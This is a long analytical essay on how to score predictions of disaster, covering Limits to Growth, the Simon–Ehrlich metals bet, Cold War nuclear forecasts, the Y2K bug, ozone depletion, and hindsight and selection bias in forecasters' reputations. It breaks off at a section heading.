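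*The Limits to Growth* (1972) concluded that if current trends continued, the world would reach the limits to growth within a hundred years, and that the most probable result was a sudden and uncontrollable decline. The prediction runs to 2072, so it has not yet come true or failed.

Critics usually quote a table from the book instead. It shows how long known reserves would last if consumption kept growing exponentially, with 9 years for gold and 20 for oil. With five times the known reserves, gold would last 29 years and oil 50. The Limits to Growth used these figures to show that exponential growth uses up even a much larger supply surprisingly soon, not to forecast when either would run out. Read as forecasts, the shorter figures meant that gold would run out around 1981 and oil around 1992. Even the longer periods have now passed, and miners and drillers are still producing plenty of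 both. Reserves are only what companies have found and can profitably extract, and when prices rise, companies look for more.

Graham Turner, an Australian physicist, found in 2008 that thirty years of data fitted the model's standard run well. In 2021 Gaya Herrington, then at the accounting firm KPMG, compared newer data with four scenarios. The data best fitted a run with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and a run with very rapid technological progress, in which growth stops but the decline is much milder. In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters to match data up to 2022. Their version still predicted a collapse, with peaks somewhat later and higher than in the standard run.

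These studies give little reason to favor the scenarios that end in collapse over those that don't, although supporters often describe them as confirmation. The two kinds of scenario look much alike until about 2020, so the data fit both almost equally well and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Nebel's result is an even weaker test, because a model built to overshoot and collapse will usually do so after someone fits it to a period of growth. If the standard run is right, industrial output per person should fall clearly and permanently within the next decade or two, which would be real evidence.

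### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

The economist Julian Simon thought shortages of raw materials would not last. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, and people respond by using less of it, finding new deposits, inventing substitutes and recycling. Simon expected these responses to push the price below where it had started. In 1980 he offered to bet on this and let Ehrlich choose the materials and the period.

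Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Holdren and John Harte, picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and put an imaginary $200 into each. Simon would pay the difference if the $1,000 basket cost more, after inflation, in September 1990 than in September 1980, and Ehrlich would pay it if the basket cost less. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a check for $576.07.

All five metals had become cheaper. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) calculates from average annual prices that tin and tungsten prices had fallen by more than 60% and copper prices by around 20%. Nickel and chromium prices had fallen only slightly, and both would have been higher than at the start if the bet had ended in 1989.

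Simon was lucky in which decade the bet covered. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, replayed the bet for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of them. The actual decade was among the 15 worst for him, and 1998 to 2008 would have been his best. Emmett and Grabowski, in *Better lucky than good* (2022), used only what the two men could have known in 1980 and found that Ehrlich should have won more often than not if he had chosen his basket carefully.

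Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy, who admire Simon, got a different answer in an article on HumanProgress. They divided each metal's price by the hourly pay of American blue-collar workers, which shows how long one of them has to work to buy the metal.

| Count | What it compares | Share of bets Ehrlich wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | Basket price after inflation, 99 periods | 61.6% |
| Our World in Data | Each metal separately, by decade since 1900 | About half |
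| HumanProgress | Basket price in hours of work, 110 periods | 45.8% |
| HumanProgress, without war years | The same, 73 periods | 30.1% |

The last row deserves the least weight. Pooley and Tupy remove a third of the periods by counting Korea, Vietnam and the War on Terror as wars, although the contract did cancel the bet if the United States was at war on the closing date. They also measure prices in hours of work, which is reasonable for judging whether people can afford metals. But wages rise for many reasons unrelated to how much tin is in the ground, and Simon and Ehrlich had agreed to adjust for inflation, not wages.

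The first two rows differ partly because combining the metals into a basket favored Ehrlich. Suppose one metal doubles in price and another halves. If the metals are scored separately, each man wins one. But $200 of the first becomes $400 and $200 of the second becomes $100, so the basket rises from $400 to $500 and Ehrlich wins. A price can rise by several hundred percent but can't fall by more than 100%, so he could win most such bets even if metals didn't tend to become more expensive.

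Our World in Data finds that inflation-adjusted metal prices have changed little since 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel a year. This is much stronger evidence for Simon's view than the result of the bet. Ehrlich was probably unlucky in the 1980s, but he expected growing demand to make metals steadily scarcer, and a century of growing demand has not done so.

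Losing the bet did not persuade Ehrlich that he was wrong. Donella Meadows quotes him comparing Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says how well things are going as he passes the 10th floor. Ehrlich still expected metal prices to rise "eventually", but he was more worried about the planet's ability to absorb damage. Metal prices were a poor test of his views, which were mainly about food and the environment, though he had chosen the metals himself. The falling man is a weak comparison, because anyone can calculate when he will hit the ground, and Ehrlich no longer gave a date for the disaster he expected.

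### Confident predictions of nuclear war

No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on August 9, 1945. Many well-known people did not expect nuclear weapons to go unused for so long.

| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| H. G. Wells, 1945 | "The end of everything we call life is close at hand" | None |
| Bertrand Russell, 1951 | Extinction, a collapse into barbarism, or one world government | 2000 |
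| C. P. Snow, 1960 | "Some of those bombs are going off" | 1970 |
| Hans Morgenthau, 1979 | "A strategic nuclear war" | None |
| Jonathan Schell, 1982 | Humanity will "end it all" or abolish nuclear weapons | "Soon" |

None of these things has happened, but only Russell and Snow gave a deadline. Wells does not really belong on the list. In *Mind at the End of Its Tether*, which he wrote when he was old and ill, he blamed a mysterious change in the universe, not nuclear weapons.

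The prediction by Snow, a British novelist who had trained as a scientist, comes closest to a plain failure, but it was conditional. In a 2018 essay on the Cato Institute's website, the political scientist John Mueller reports that Snow called it a "certainty" that several nuclear weapons would go off within ten years. In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, Snow predicted this if governments failed to agree on stopping nuclear tests, the arms race sped up and other countries joined it. China and several other states would then have bombs within six years, and some bombs would go off within ten.

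Snow's conditions were only partly met. The American and Soviet arsenals kept growing and China tested a bomb in 1964, but in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all tests except those underground. This partial ban does not seem enough to void the prediction, because Snow did not think such a ban would remove the danger. Nor does the prediction seem to have succeeded. The ordinary explosives in American hydrogen bombs went off when bombers crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, but there was no nuclear explosion, which is plainly what Snow meant. Because he used the word "certainty", he should lose most of his credit for the prediction, though not quite all of it.

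Snow's reasoning was better than his ten-year deadline. He argued that if enough countries make enough bombs, some will eventually explode "through accident, or folly, or madness". That is true of any risk that never falls to zero, but it gives no reason to expect the explosion in ten years rather than a thousand. To be 99% sure of an event within ten years, one has to think it has a 37% chance of happening each year, and Snow's argument doesn't support a number like that.

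Morgenthau made his prediction in a private conversation. The law professor Francis Boyle, writing in Scoop's *2011*, recalls visiting him in Manhattan on November 10, 1979, eight months before Morgenthau died, and asking about the future of international relations. Morgenthau answered that the world was heading for a third world war and that he did not believe "anything can be done to prevent it". Like Foch's remark about a twenty-year armistice, the quotation depends on someone else's report, but inventing it would not have given anyone a successful prediction.

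Schell, an American journalist, offered a choice between two outcomes, but governments have taken neither. They have cut the world's stock of warheads by more than 80% since the mid-1980s and kept the rest. Russell's three possibilities also left out this middle course, in which several rival countries keep their weapons for decades without using them. Russell allowed for "something quite unforeseeable", but Churchill foresaw almost exactly this outcome in 1955, when he said that safety might be "the sturdy child of terror".

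Mueller thinks Churchill was wrong too, because leaders who remembered World War II would have avoided another such war even without nuclear weapons. He concludes that either we are the luckiest people in history or the risks were overstated.

### What 81 quiet years show

Mueller leaves out a third possibility, that the risk was real but small enough each year that avoiding an attack did not take much luck. If the chance of a nuclear attack is r in every year, and the years are independent, the chance of 81 years without one is (1 − r)⁸¹.

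| Annual risk | Chance of 81 quiet years |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 67% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 5% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

If the risk of a nuclear attack were 1% a year, 81 years without one would be only slightly less likely than heads on a coin toss. At 2%, such a run would be lucky but not astonishing. At 5%, it would be very surprising. At 37%, the annual risk that would make an attack nearly certain within a decade, it would be practically impossible. The 81 years are strong evidence against the most alarmed forecasts of the Cold War, but they don't show that the danger was trivial. If the risk is 1% a year, there is a 56% chance of a nuclear attack in the next 81 years.

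The years without nuclear war should still lower people's estimates of the risk somewhat. Suppose someone in 1945 thought the annual risk was equally likely to be 1%, 2% or 5%, which averages about 2.7%. After 81 years without nuclear war, that person should assign these possibilities probabilities of 68%, 30% and 2%. The average falls to 1.4%, about half its original value.

Modern Diplomacy's *Primal Connections* (2025) objects to calculations of this kind. It argues that true probabilities must come from how often similar events have happened, and that nothing can be extrapolated here because there has never been a nuclear war between nuclear-armed countries. The record cannot supply a single reliable figure, but a record with no such wars still fits some figures much better than others, as the table shows. If the objection ruled out every estimate, it would also rule out the reassuring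 ones.

The risk has also varied from year to year, which is a more serious problem. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. Suppose it was one in three that year and 0.5% in each of the other 80. The chance of no attack in the whole period is then 45%, almost the same as with a steady 1% a year. We can't distinguish these two histories by counting years without an attack, yet their lessons are very different, because in the first most of the danger came from a single crisis that better diplomacy might have avoided. The count is also weak evidence about the risk of extinction, since nobody would be left to make it after a war that killed everyone.

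### What near misses add

Near misses give some information about the years in which no catastrophe happened. *The Present Danger*, a Cold War essay, cites a count by Barry Blechman and Stephen Kaplan of the Brookings Institution, who found 19 incidents involving American strategic nuclear forces between November 1946 and October 1973, or about one every 17 months. The essay suggests that the lack of a catastrophe might be a miracle.

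Whether it was a miracle depends on how close each incident came to war. If each had a 1% chance of ending in a nuclear attack, there was an 83% chance that none of the 19 would. At 5% each, that chance falls to 38%, and at 10% each, to 14%. The number of incidents does not show which of these per-incident chances is right. Many of the 19 were deliberate threats, such as moving bombers to impress an opponent, and governments usually try to keep control of the threats they make.

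False alarms in warning systems are more worrying because nobody plans them. On November 9, 1979, the day before Morgenthau spoke to Boyle, a computer at the American air defense headquarters falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the radars and satellites, which showed no attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

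People draw opposite conclusions from these near misses, which show that equipment on both sides could report an attack that wasn't happening, but also that people checked the warnings before deciding whether to fire. Hearing about Petrov should make someone more worried if they had assumed the machines were reliable, and less worried if they had assumed officers would obey them. On the whole, the near misses make an annual risk of one in ten thousand hard to believe, because they show several ways in which a war could have started by mistake. An annual risk of 5% is also hard to believe, because the chance of going 81 years without a nuclear war would then be only 1.6%.

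### How much one outcome can prove

The same arithmetic applies to any warning that comes with a probability. Suppose two forecasters seem equally trustworthy. The first gives a disaster a 1% chance by some deadline, and the second gives it a higher chance, p. Once the deadline passes, the forecaster who gave the higher probability to what happened deserves more trust than before. The odds in favor of the second forecaster are multiplied by (1 − p) ÷ 0.99 if the disaster did not happen, and by p ÷ 0.01 if it did.

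| Probability the alarmed forecaster gave | Trust afterward if nothing happened | Trust afterward if disaster came |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 91% |
| 50% | 34% | 98% |
| 75% | 20% | 99% |
| 99% | 1% | 99% |
| 100% | 0% | 99% |

Suppose a reader starts with 50% confidence in each of two forecasters, where the alternative is that there was no danger. If the deadline passes without a catastrophe, confidence in the one who said 10% falls by less than three percentage points, while confidence in the one who claimed to be certain falls to zero. Confidence in Russell, who gave a 75% chance of extinction by 2000 in his 1963 interview, falls to 20%, which seriously weakens his estimate but doesn't refute it. One missed deadline was therefore enough to discredit Ehrlich's prologue, but it would have been very weak evidence against a biologist who had warned of a 10% chance of worldwide famine.

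A forecaster who gives a disaster a 10% chance therefore loses almost no credibility if it doesn't happen, and gains nearly as much as someone who was certain if it does. A forecaster who gives many such warnings is less protected. If the disasters are independent and each has a 10% chance, the chance that none of them happens is 35% for ten warnings and only 4% for thirty. This calculation doesn't apply to thirty warnings about the same nuclear war, because they all depend on whether that one war happens.

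A forecaster can also make a cautious warning easier to test by saying what should happen before the disaster. Ehrlich, for example, wrote that food production in poor countries fell further behind population each year and would keep doing so until people starved in huge numbers. Readers could check that claim after each year's harvest, and by the end of the 1970s it had proved wrong.

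## The Y2K bug and the ozone layer: disasters predicted and then acted on

Most people who warn of a disaster hope somebody will stop it, unlike Ehrlich, who said that nothing could prevent the famines. If governments or companies act and no disaster follows, the warning may have been false, or it may have worked. A table like Finley's would count a self-defeating prediction, one that led people to prevent the disaster, as a false alarm. Finley didn't have this problem because people who read his forecasts couldn't stop a tornado.

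The Y2K computer bug and the thinning of the ozone layer are the best-known warnings that people acted on. In both cases experts described a technical fault, people spent heavily on fixing it, and the worst did not happen. Yet people usually remember Y2K as a panic over nothing, which is how skeptics of AI risk tend to cite it, and the ozone layer as a disaster that a treaty prevented.

### The two-digit year

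From the 1950s on, programmers saved scarce computer memory by storing only the last two digits of a year. To calculate the age of someone born in 1965, a program subtracted 65 from the current two-digit year. In 1999 that gave 34, but in 2000 it would give −65. A program that sorted records by date would put January 2000 before December 1999, and one that checked credit cards might treat a card expiring in "00" as having expired in 1900.

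Correcting a single date was easy, but a large bank or government department had millions of lines of code, much of it written decades earlier by people who had since left. Programmers had to find every date and then make sure that programs could still exchange data correctly. Many took a shortcut and had the computer treat low two-digit years, such as 00 to 19, as 2000 to 2019, which only postponed the problem.

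Some programs failed before 2000 because they handled future dates. In 1997 Produce Palace, a Michigan grocery, sued the supplier of its cash registers because the registers crashed when customers paid with cards expiring in 2000. Such cases show that the fault was real in unrepaired software, but they are much weaker evidence of what would have happened if thousands of programs had failed in the same week.

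### What people predicted

Robert Bemer, an American computer scientist, warned about two-digit years in 1971, but few people listened. Companies did notice "Doomsday 2000," a 1993 article by the Canadian consultant Peter de Jager in the trade paper *Computerworld*. De Jager argued that businesses would be in serious trouble if they did not start repairs soon. By early 1999 he was saying that programmers had done enough to avoid the worst.

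Others kept predicting disaster. Gary North, an American writer with a large following among Christian survivalists, believed that it was already too late for repairs and that banks and power grids would collapse. Edward Yardeni, the chief economist of Deutsche Bank's American securities business, was more careful. In 1998 he put the chance of a worldwide recession in 2000 at 70%. The world economy grew by more than 4% that year, so his forecast scores a poor 0.49 on the 0-to-1 scale used for Russell's.

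De Jager had described what would happen without repairs, whereas North and Yardeni predicted what would happen given the repairs they knew were under way. They expected those repairs to fail or fall short, so the repairs' success would not excuse their forecasts. North's prediction was a false alarm. Only de Jager's warning is hard to classify, because it could have been either false or effective.

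### What it cost and what broke

The US Commerce Department estimated that American companies and governments would spend about $100 billion on Y2K. Worldwide estimates ranged from about $300 billion to $600 billion. These totals are rough and include new computers that many owners would have bought within a few years anyway. The Federal Reserve stored an extra $50 billion in banknotes in case people emptied their accounts. American and Russian officers sat together in Colorado over the New Year to make sure neither side mistook a computer error for a missile attack.

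Some systems failed on or soon after January 1, 2000, but no country lost its power grid or its banking system. The US military could not process data from some of its spy satellites for several hours. Monitoring equipment failed at Japanese nuclear plants, without affecting safety. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 because its computer treated a tape as a hundred years overdue. The most harmful known failure was in Sheffield, England, where a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff did not discover the mistake until May.

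### The countries that did little

The best evidence that the world overreacted comes from countries and businesses that prepared late or hardly at all. Italy and Russia had done far less than the United States and Britain, and in 1999 the US State Department was worried enough to let embassy staff leave Russia and three of its neighbors. Many small businesses chose to wait and fix whatever failed. None of these countries or businesses seems to have suffered much more than those that had spent heavily. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that for most organizations, waiting would have been better.

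Defenders of the repairs reply that the latecomers benefited from other people's work. Much of the software in Italian and Russian offices came from American companies, which had sent corrected versions to customers everywhere. Latecomers could also copy methods that others had paid to develop. And Russia relied less on computers, so failures would have done less damage there.

Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that unrepaired computers would have caused serious disruption, and is certain that nothing would have happened if the danger was imaginary. How far a quiet New Year in one country should lower that confidence depends on how likely the quiet was if the danger was real, and this dispute is about that likelihood. The percentages in the middle column are illustrative.

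| Country | Chance of a quiet New Year if the danger was real | Confidence in the danger afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired its own systems | 95% | 49% |
| Did little but used software repaired abroad | 60% | 38% |
| Did nothing and used its own unrepaired software | 10% | 9% |

The quiet New Year in the United States, the fact people cite most often, is therefore almost no evidence either way. Italy and Russia belong in or near the bottom row if Quiggin is right, and in the middle row if the reply to him is right. Counting more such countries adds less evidence than one might expect, because they all used much of the same software.

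The reply works well for standard products, such as an operating system or an accounting package. It works less well for programs that organizations wrote for themselves, because no American company would have fixed an Italian town's payroll system. If unrepaired local programs had been as dangerous as the alarmists said, there should have been at least a few dozen serious local breakdowns. There were hardly any, which suggests that staff could usually cope by correcting wrong dates by hand.

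Testers kept finding real faults in large billing, pension and banking systems, so on balance the engineers were right that these systems needed repair. The prediction that whole societies would stop working was wrong, and probably would have been wrong even if much less had been spent on repairs. Nobody can say how much less, because most companies never published what their programmers found.

### Molina and Rowland's chemistry

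Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are synthetic gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They seemed ideal because they do not burn, poison people or react with much else. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, pointed out that this stability was the problem. Nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms. Each atom then attacks ozone, the form of oxygen that shields the ground from most of the sun's ultraviolet light, in two steps:

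1. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
2. ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then gives up that oxygen atom in a second step and can react again. A single chlorine atom can therefore destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. Because CFCs last for decades or longer, the damage would continue long after people stopped releasing them.

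The companies that made CFCs objected that this was a theory and that nobody had measured any loss of ozone. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop making them if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. Skeptics could also point out that the forecasts kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss of ozone at about 7% in 1976, 16% in 1979 and only 2 to 4% in 1984. A reasonable person could have concluded from those figures in 1984 that the problem was fading.

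The objection that nobody had seen any ozone loss reflected the limits of the instruments of the time. In *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, Guan, Santer and colleagues (2026) ran a climate model many times to separate human effects from natural variation. They found that modern satellites could have detected the damage high above the tropics as early as 1957, and across nearly the whole upper stratosphere by 1974. The earliest damage came mostly from carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent, rather than from CFCs. According to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), misplaced certainty about the absence of harm delayed action in most of the cases examined. But the agency chose mostly real hazards, so its cases cannot show how often such certainty is misplaced.

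### The hole nobody predicted

In 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone levels above their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. This "ozone hole" was far larger than any loss that had been forecast, and it was in an unexpected place. The reactions Molina and Rowland had described destroy ozone mostly in the upper stratosphere, but the hole was lower down and only over Antarctica.

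Chemists soon worked out why. Thin clouds form in the extreme cold of the polar winter, and reactions on the cloud particles convert harmless chlorine compounds into destructive ones. When the sun returns in spring, the chlorine destroys most of the ozone in that layer within weeks. In September 1987 scientists flew instruments into the hole and found that reactive chlorine rose sharply just where ozone fell.

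The 1974 theory predicted ozone loss in the upper stratosphere, and Guan and colleagues note that observers did not report this loss until the late 1980s. Molina and Rowland were therefore right about the cause and eventually right about the effect they had described, and anyone who judged them in 1984, before those reports, would have been too harsh. But they did not predict the ozone hole, which was the worst damage and the reason the public became alarmed.

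### The Montreal Protocol and the recovery

Some governments had banned CFCs in most spray cans by 1980. Under the Montreal Protocol, adopted on September 16, 1987, countries agreed to halve their production of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and they later tightened this to a complete phase-out. Every country has since ratified the protocol. In March 1988, after an international panel reported that ozone was thinning well beyond Antarctica, DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs.

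About 230 scientists from 30 countries contributed to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), the latest full official assessment. They expect ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The next full report is due at the end of this year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

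The ozone layer is recovering more slowly and less evenly than the treaty's reputation suggests. The 2022 assessment found no sign of recovery in the lower stratosphere outside the polar regions, and only weak evidence that total ozone was increasing anywhere but over Antarctica. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports on a new study of ozone-destroying chemicals that factories still legally use as raw materials for other products. Leaks of these chemicals could delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years.

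The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since the early 1990s, according to WMO (2026), the United Nations weather agency. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA (2026) attributes to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica. It averaged 25 million square kilometers, and would have been up to 3.5 million larger if the air had held as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000.

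### The world without the treaty

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which production of CFCs and other ozone-destroying chemicals went on growing, at 3% a year. The simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Polar ozone losses lasted all year. In the 2050s, ozone in the lower tropical stratosphere collapsed to almost nothing within about five years. By 2060, sunburn-causing ultraviolet light had more than doubled in summer at northern middle latitudes.

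The figure for 2065 needs some caution because it assumes that production grew by 3% a year from 1987, which would have multiplied it by ten. Governments would surely have acted before two-thirds of the ozone was gone, so the simulation shows the effect of unlimited growth rather than what would have happened if the Montreal talks had failed. The figure for 2020 depends less on this assumption and is still bad.

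*Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* compared runs of the same model with and without the treaty. The run with the treaty closely matched measured ozone, which gives some reason to trust the run without it. By the early 2010s, the run without the treaty had about 5% less ozone over the tropics and much larger losses toward the poles. The tropical difference was about the size of the model's error there, so the results for the polar and middle latitudes are better evidence.

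In *Success of Montreal Protocol Demonstrated by Comparing High-Quality UV Measurements*, McKenzie and colleagues tested the result that matters most to people, the amount of ultraviolet light reaching the ground. Without the treaty, ultraviolet light should have increased by about 20% at middle latitudes between the early 1990s and the late 2010s. The measurements, described in the review *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions*, came from 17 mostly unpolluted sites between the Arctic and the South Pole. Where the records were long enough to show a trend, it was small or indistinguishable from zero, as the simulation with the treaty had predicted.

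Steady ultraviolet light alone does not settle whether CFCs were harmful, because it would also have stayed steady if they were harmless. But harmless CFCs would not explain the changes in ozone. Ozone in the upper stratosphere fell while chlorine was building up and began to rise again after chlorine started to decline, and the hole appeared where chlorine was most reactive.

### Scoring a conditional warning

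The evidence about ozone is much stronger than the evidence about Y2K, even though there is only one atmosphere to study, while computer owners who prepared for Y2K can be compared with owners who did nothing. A chlorine atom reacts with ozone in the same way in a laboratory as above Antarctica, so scientists can measure the reaction and calculate what more chlorine would do. The harm from Y2K depended on how thousands of different failures would combine and how well people would improvise, and nobody had a tested model of that.

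Each warning should be scored as a conditional claim about how likely the disaster was to happen by a given date if nobody acted. Once people have acted, the absence of the disaster cannot test that claim. Testing it requires independent evidence of what would have happened otherwise, which can come from places that did not act, measurements of the cause, or a model that has already matched the real world. The action must also have been early and large enough to explain the outcome. The American vaccinations of 1976, for example, cannot explain why swine flu also failed to spread in countries that vaccinated nobody. Without such evidence, the warning should stay unscored, because counting it as a success would let anyone whose prediction failed claim to have prevented the disaster.

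By this rule, Molina and Rowland's warning was correct but incomplete. De Jager's warning was correct about the fault, but its prediction of how much damage the fault would do is unproven.

A conditional warning also differs from a forecast of what will happen, which requires a guess about whether people will act. Suppose a scientist thinks a disaster is 80% likely if nobody acts and 5% likely if governments do, and sees a 70% chance that they will. The overall chance is then 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 5%, or 27.5%. The scientist can honestly give either 80% or 27.5%, depending on the question. If a newspaper prints the 80% without its condition and governments then prevent the disaster, the warning will look like a failed prediction. Guessing what governments will do may be the harder part of the forecast. Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not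 expected the Montreal Protocol to work as well as it did.

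## How memory and fame distort the record of forecasts

Most people judge forecasters from memory, from press coverage after a disaster, or from accounts by politicians and writers who had taken sides, and seldom look up what the forecasters wrote. Those memories and accounts can make a forecaster look wiser or more foolish than the original texts do.

### Remembering that we knew

Baruch Fischhoff's experiments in the early 1970s started the study of hindsight bias. For *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 1975), students read about 150 words on a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and knew the mountains, so a reader could expect either side to win. One group estimated the probability of four possible outcomes without learning which had occurred. Four other groups also read a sentence saying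 which outcome had occurred, but for three of these groups the sentence was false.

| Outcome | Average probability from students told no outcome | From students told this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

The British did win, but students who believed a false ending also thought it had been fairly likely. In another class, students rated the importance of each fact on a seven-point scale. Students who had read that the British won rated the fact that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses at 5.8, while those who had read that the Gurkhas won rated it at 4.1. Fischhoff also used accounts of a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, reading that an outcome had happened made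 it seem more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

Raising the probability can be reasonable, because someone who learns that the Gurkhas won also learns something about how well they fought. Fischhoff therefore asked a second group of students to answer as if they did not know the outcome. They still rated its probability 9.2 points higher than students who did not know it. A third group guessed how students who did not know the outcome had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. This last result is the most relevant to how people judge officials after a disaster, because it means people overestimate what anyone could have foreseen.

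*I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) tested how well people remember their own forecasts. Before Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Israeli students gave probabilities for fifteen possible results of each trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao Zedong. Two weeks to several months later, Fischhoff and Beyth unexpectedly asked the students to recall their figures, or reconstruct any they had forgotten, and then to say which events had happened.

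For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had actually given. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% tended to remember giving lower probabilities, hardly more than chance. On the lines Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the answers, students remembered a 50% forecast as more than 70% if they thought the event had happened, and as less than 40% if they thought it had not.

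The students therefore forgot how often the news had surprised them. As far as they knew, about a tenth of the events they had given no chance of happening did happen. But when they recalled their forecasts, they remembered hardly any events that they had thought less than 30% likely but that happened. Someone who forgets being surprised has little reason to doubt the next forecast. According to the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, this matches the experience of intelligence analysts, who rarely appear, or allow themselves to appear, very surprised by events they follow.

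Later research suggests that hindsight bias is real but modest. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations, so a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't. The effect was larger for general-knowledge questions than for real events, so 0.39 is probably a little too high for wars and financial crises.

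FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, lists one successful attempt to repeat the original work and two failures. Chen and colleagues found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 people in 2021. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and a difference of only 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. The other failure has a similar title and a result worded almost identically, so the two may be the same experiment. Fischhoff's materials do not always produce the bias, but the evidence for it from other methods is too broad to dismiss.

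*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might. The bias mostly makes everybody feel that the disaster was foreseeable, but it does not explain why a few people become famous for having predicted it.

### Who becomes famous after a disaster

During the 2010 World Cup, an octopus named Paul in a German aquarium picked the winners of eight matches in a row by choosing between boxes of food. The chance of calling eight coin tosses correctly is 1 in 256. In *What we can learn from Paul the Octopus*, the journalist Dan Gardner points out that thousands of pundits had also made predictions, so some were bound to get everything right by luck. If 10,000 pundits had each picked eight winners by tossing a coin, about 39 would have had perfect records. Gardner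 thinks the public would have treated a human with Paul's record as an oracle.

The same selection happens after disasters, because reporters look for people who warned of that disaster and seldom check how many other disasters they had warned of. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) collects headlines from after the 2008 crisis, including "Dr. Doom" for Roubini and "He told us so". It then uses a simulation to show how misleading it can be to judge forecasts only by extreme outcomes. The simulation generated 10,000 outcomes and compared the best possible forecast with an "extremist" one that was always two and a half standard deviations higher. Over all outcomes, the average error was 0.64 for the best forecast and 2.51 for the extremist one. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist forecast had the lower average error, 1.16 against 1.35.

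A forecaster who expects scrutiny only after disasters has a reason to exaggerate. As *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains, nobody checks the forecast if the disaster does not come, and the forecaster gains a great deal if it does. Forecasters can also be punished severely for failing to warn. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for manslaughter. Higher courts later acquitted the scientists but upheld a reduced sentence for the official.

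Suppose there are five financial crises in 100 years. Firm A says every year that a crisis is certain. Firm B warns of a crisis in only four years, putting the chance at 50% each time, and is right twice. In the other 96 years it puts the chance at 3%. The scores at the bottom of the table use the same 0 to 1 scale as the earlier score for Russell's forecast, where lower is better.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
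|---|---|---|
| Hits | 5 | 2 |
| False alarms | 95 | 2 |
| Misses | 0 | 3 |
| Precision of warnings | 5% | 50% |
| Hit rate | 100% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 100% | 2% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1 | 19 |
| Score over all 100 years | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Score over the five crisis years | 0 | 0.66 |

In this example, Firm A warns of a crisis every year for a century, while Firm B does so in only four years. After each of the century's five crises, reporters look for who predicted it. They find A all five times and B only twice, both times alongside A. By the fifth crisis, A can truthfully advertise that it has predicted every crisis for a century, while B is known for missing three. Yet A's warnings carried no information because it gave one every year, whereas a crisis was ten times as likely in a year when B gave a warning as in an average year. Lerch and colleagues show that the distortion disappears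 if the cases are sorted by what the forecaster predicted instead of by what happened. Sorted this way, the record shows that A's warnings were right in 5 out of 100 years and B's in 2 out of 4.

### Denrell and Fang's study

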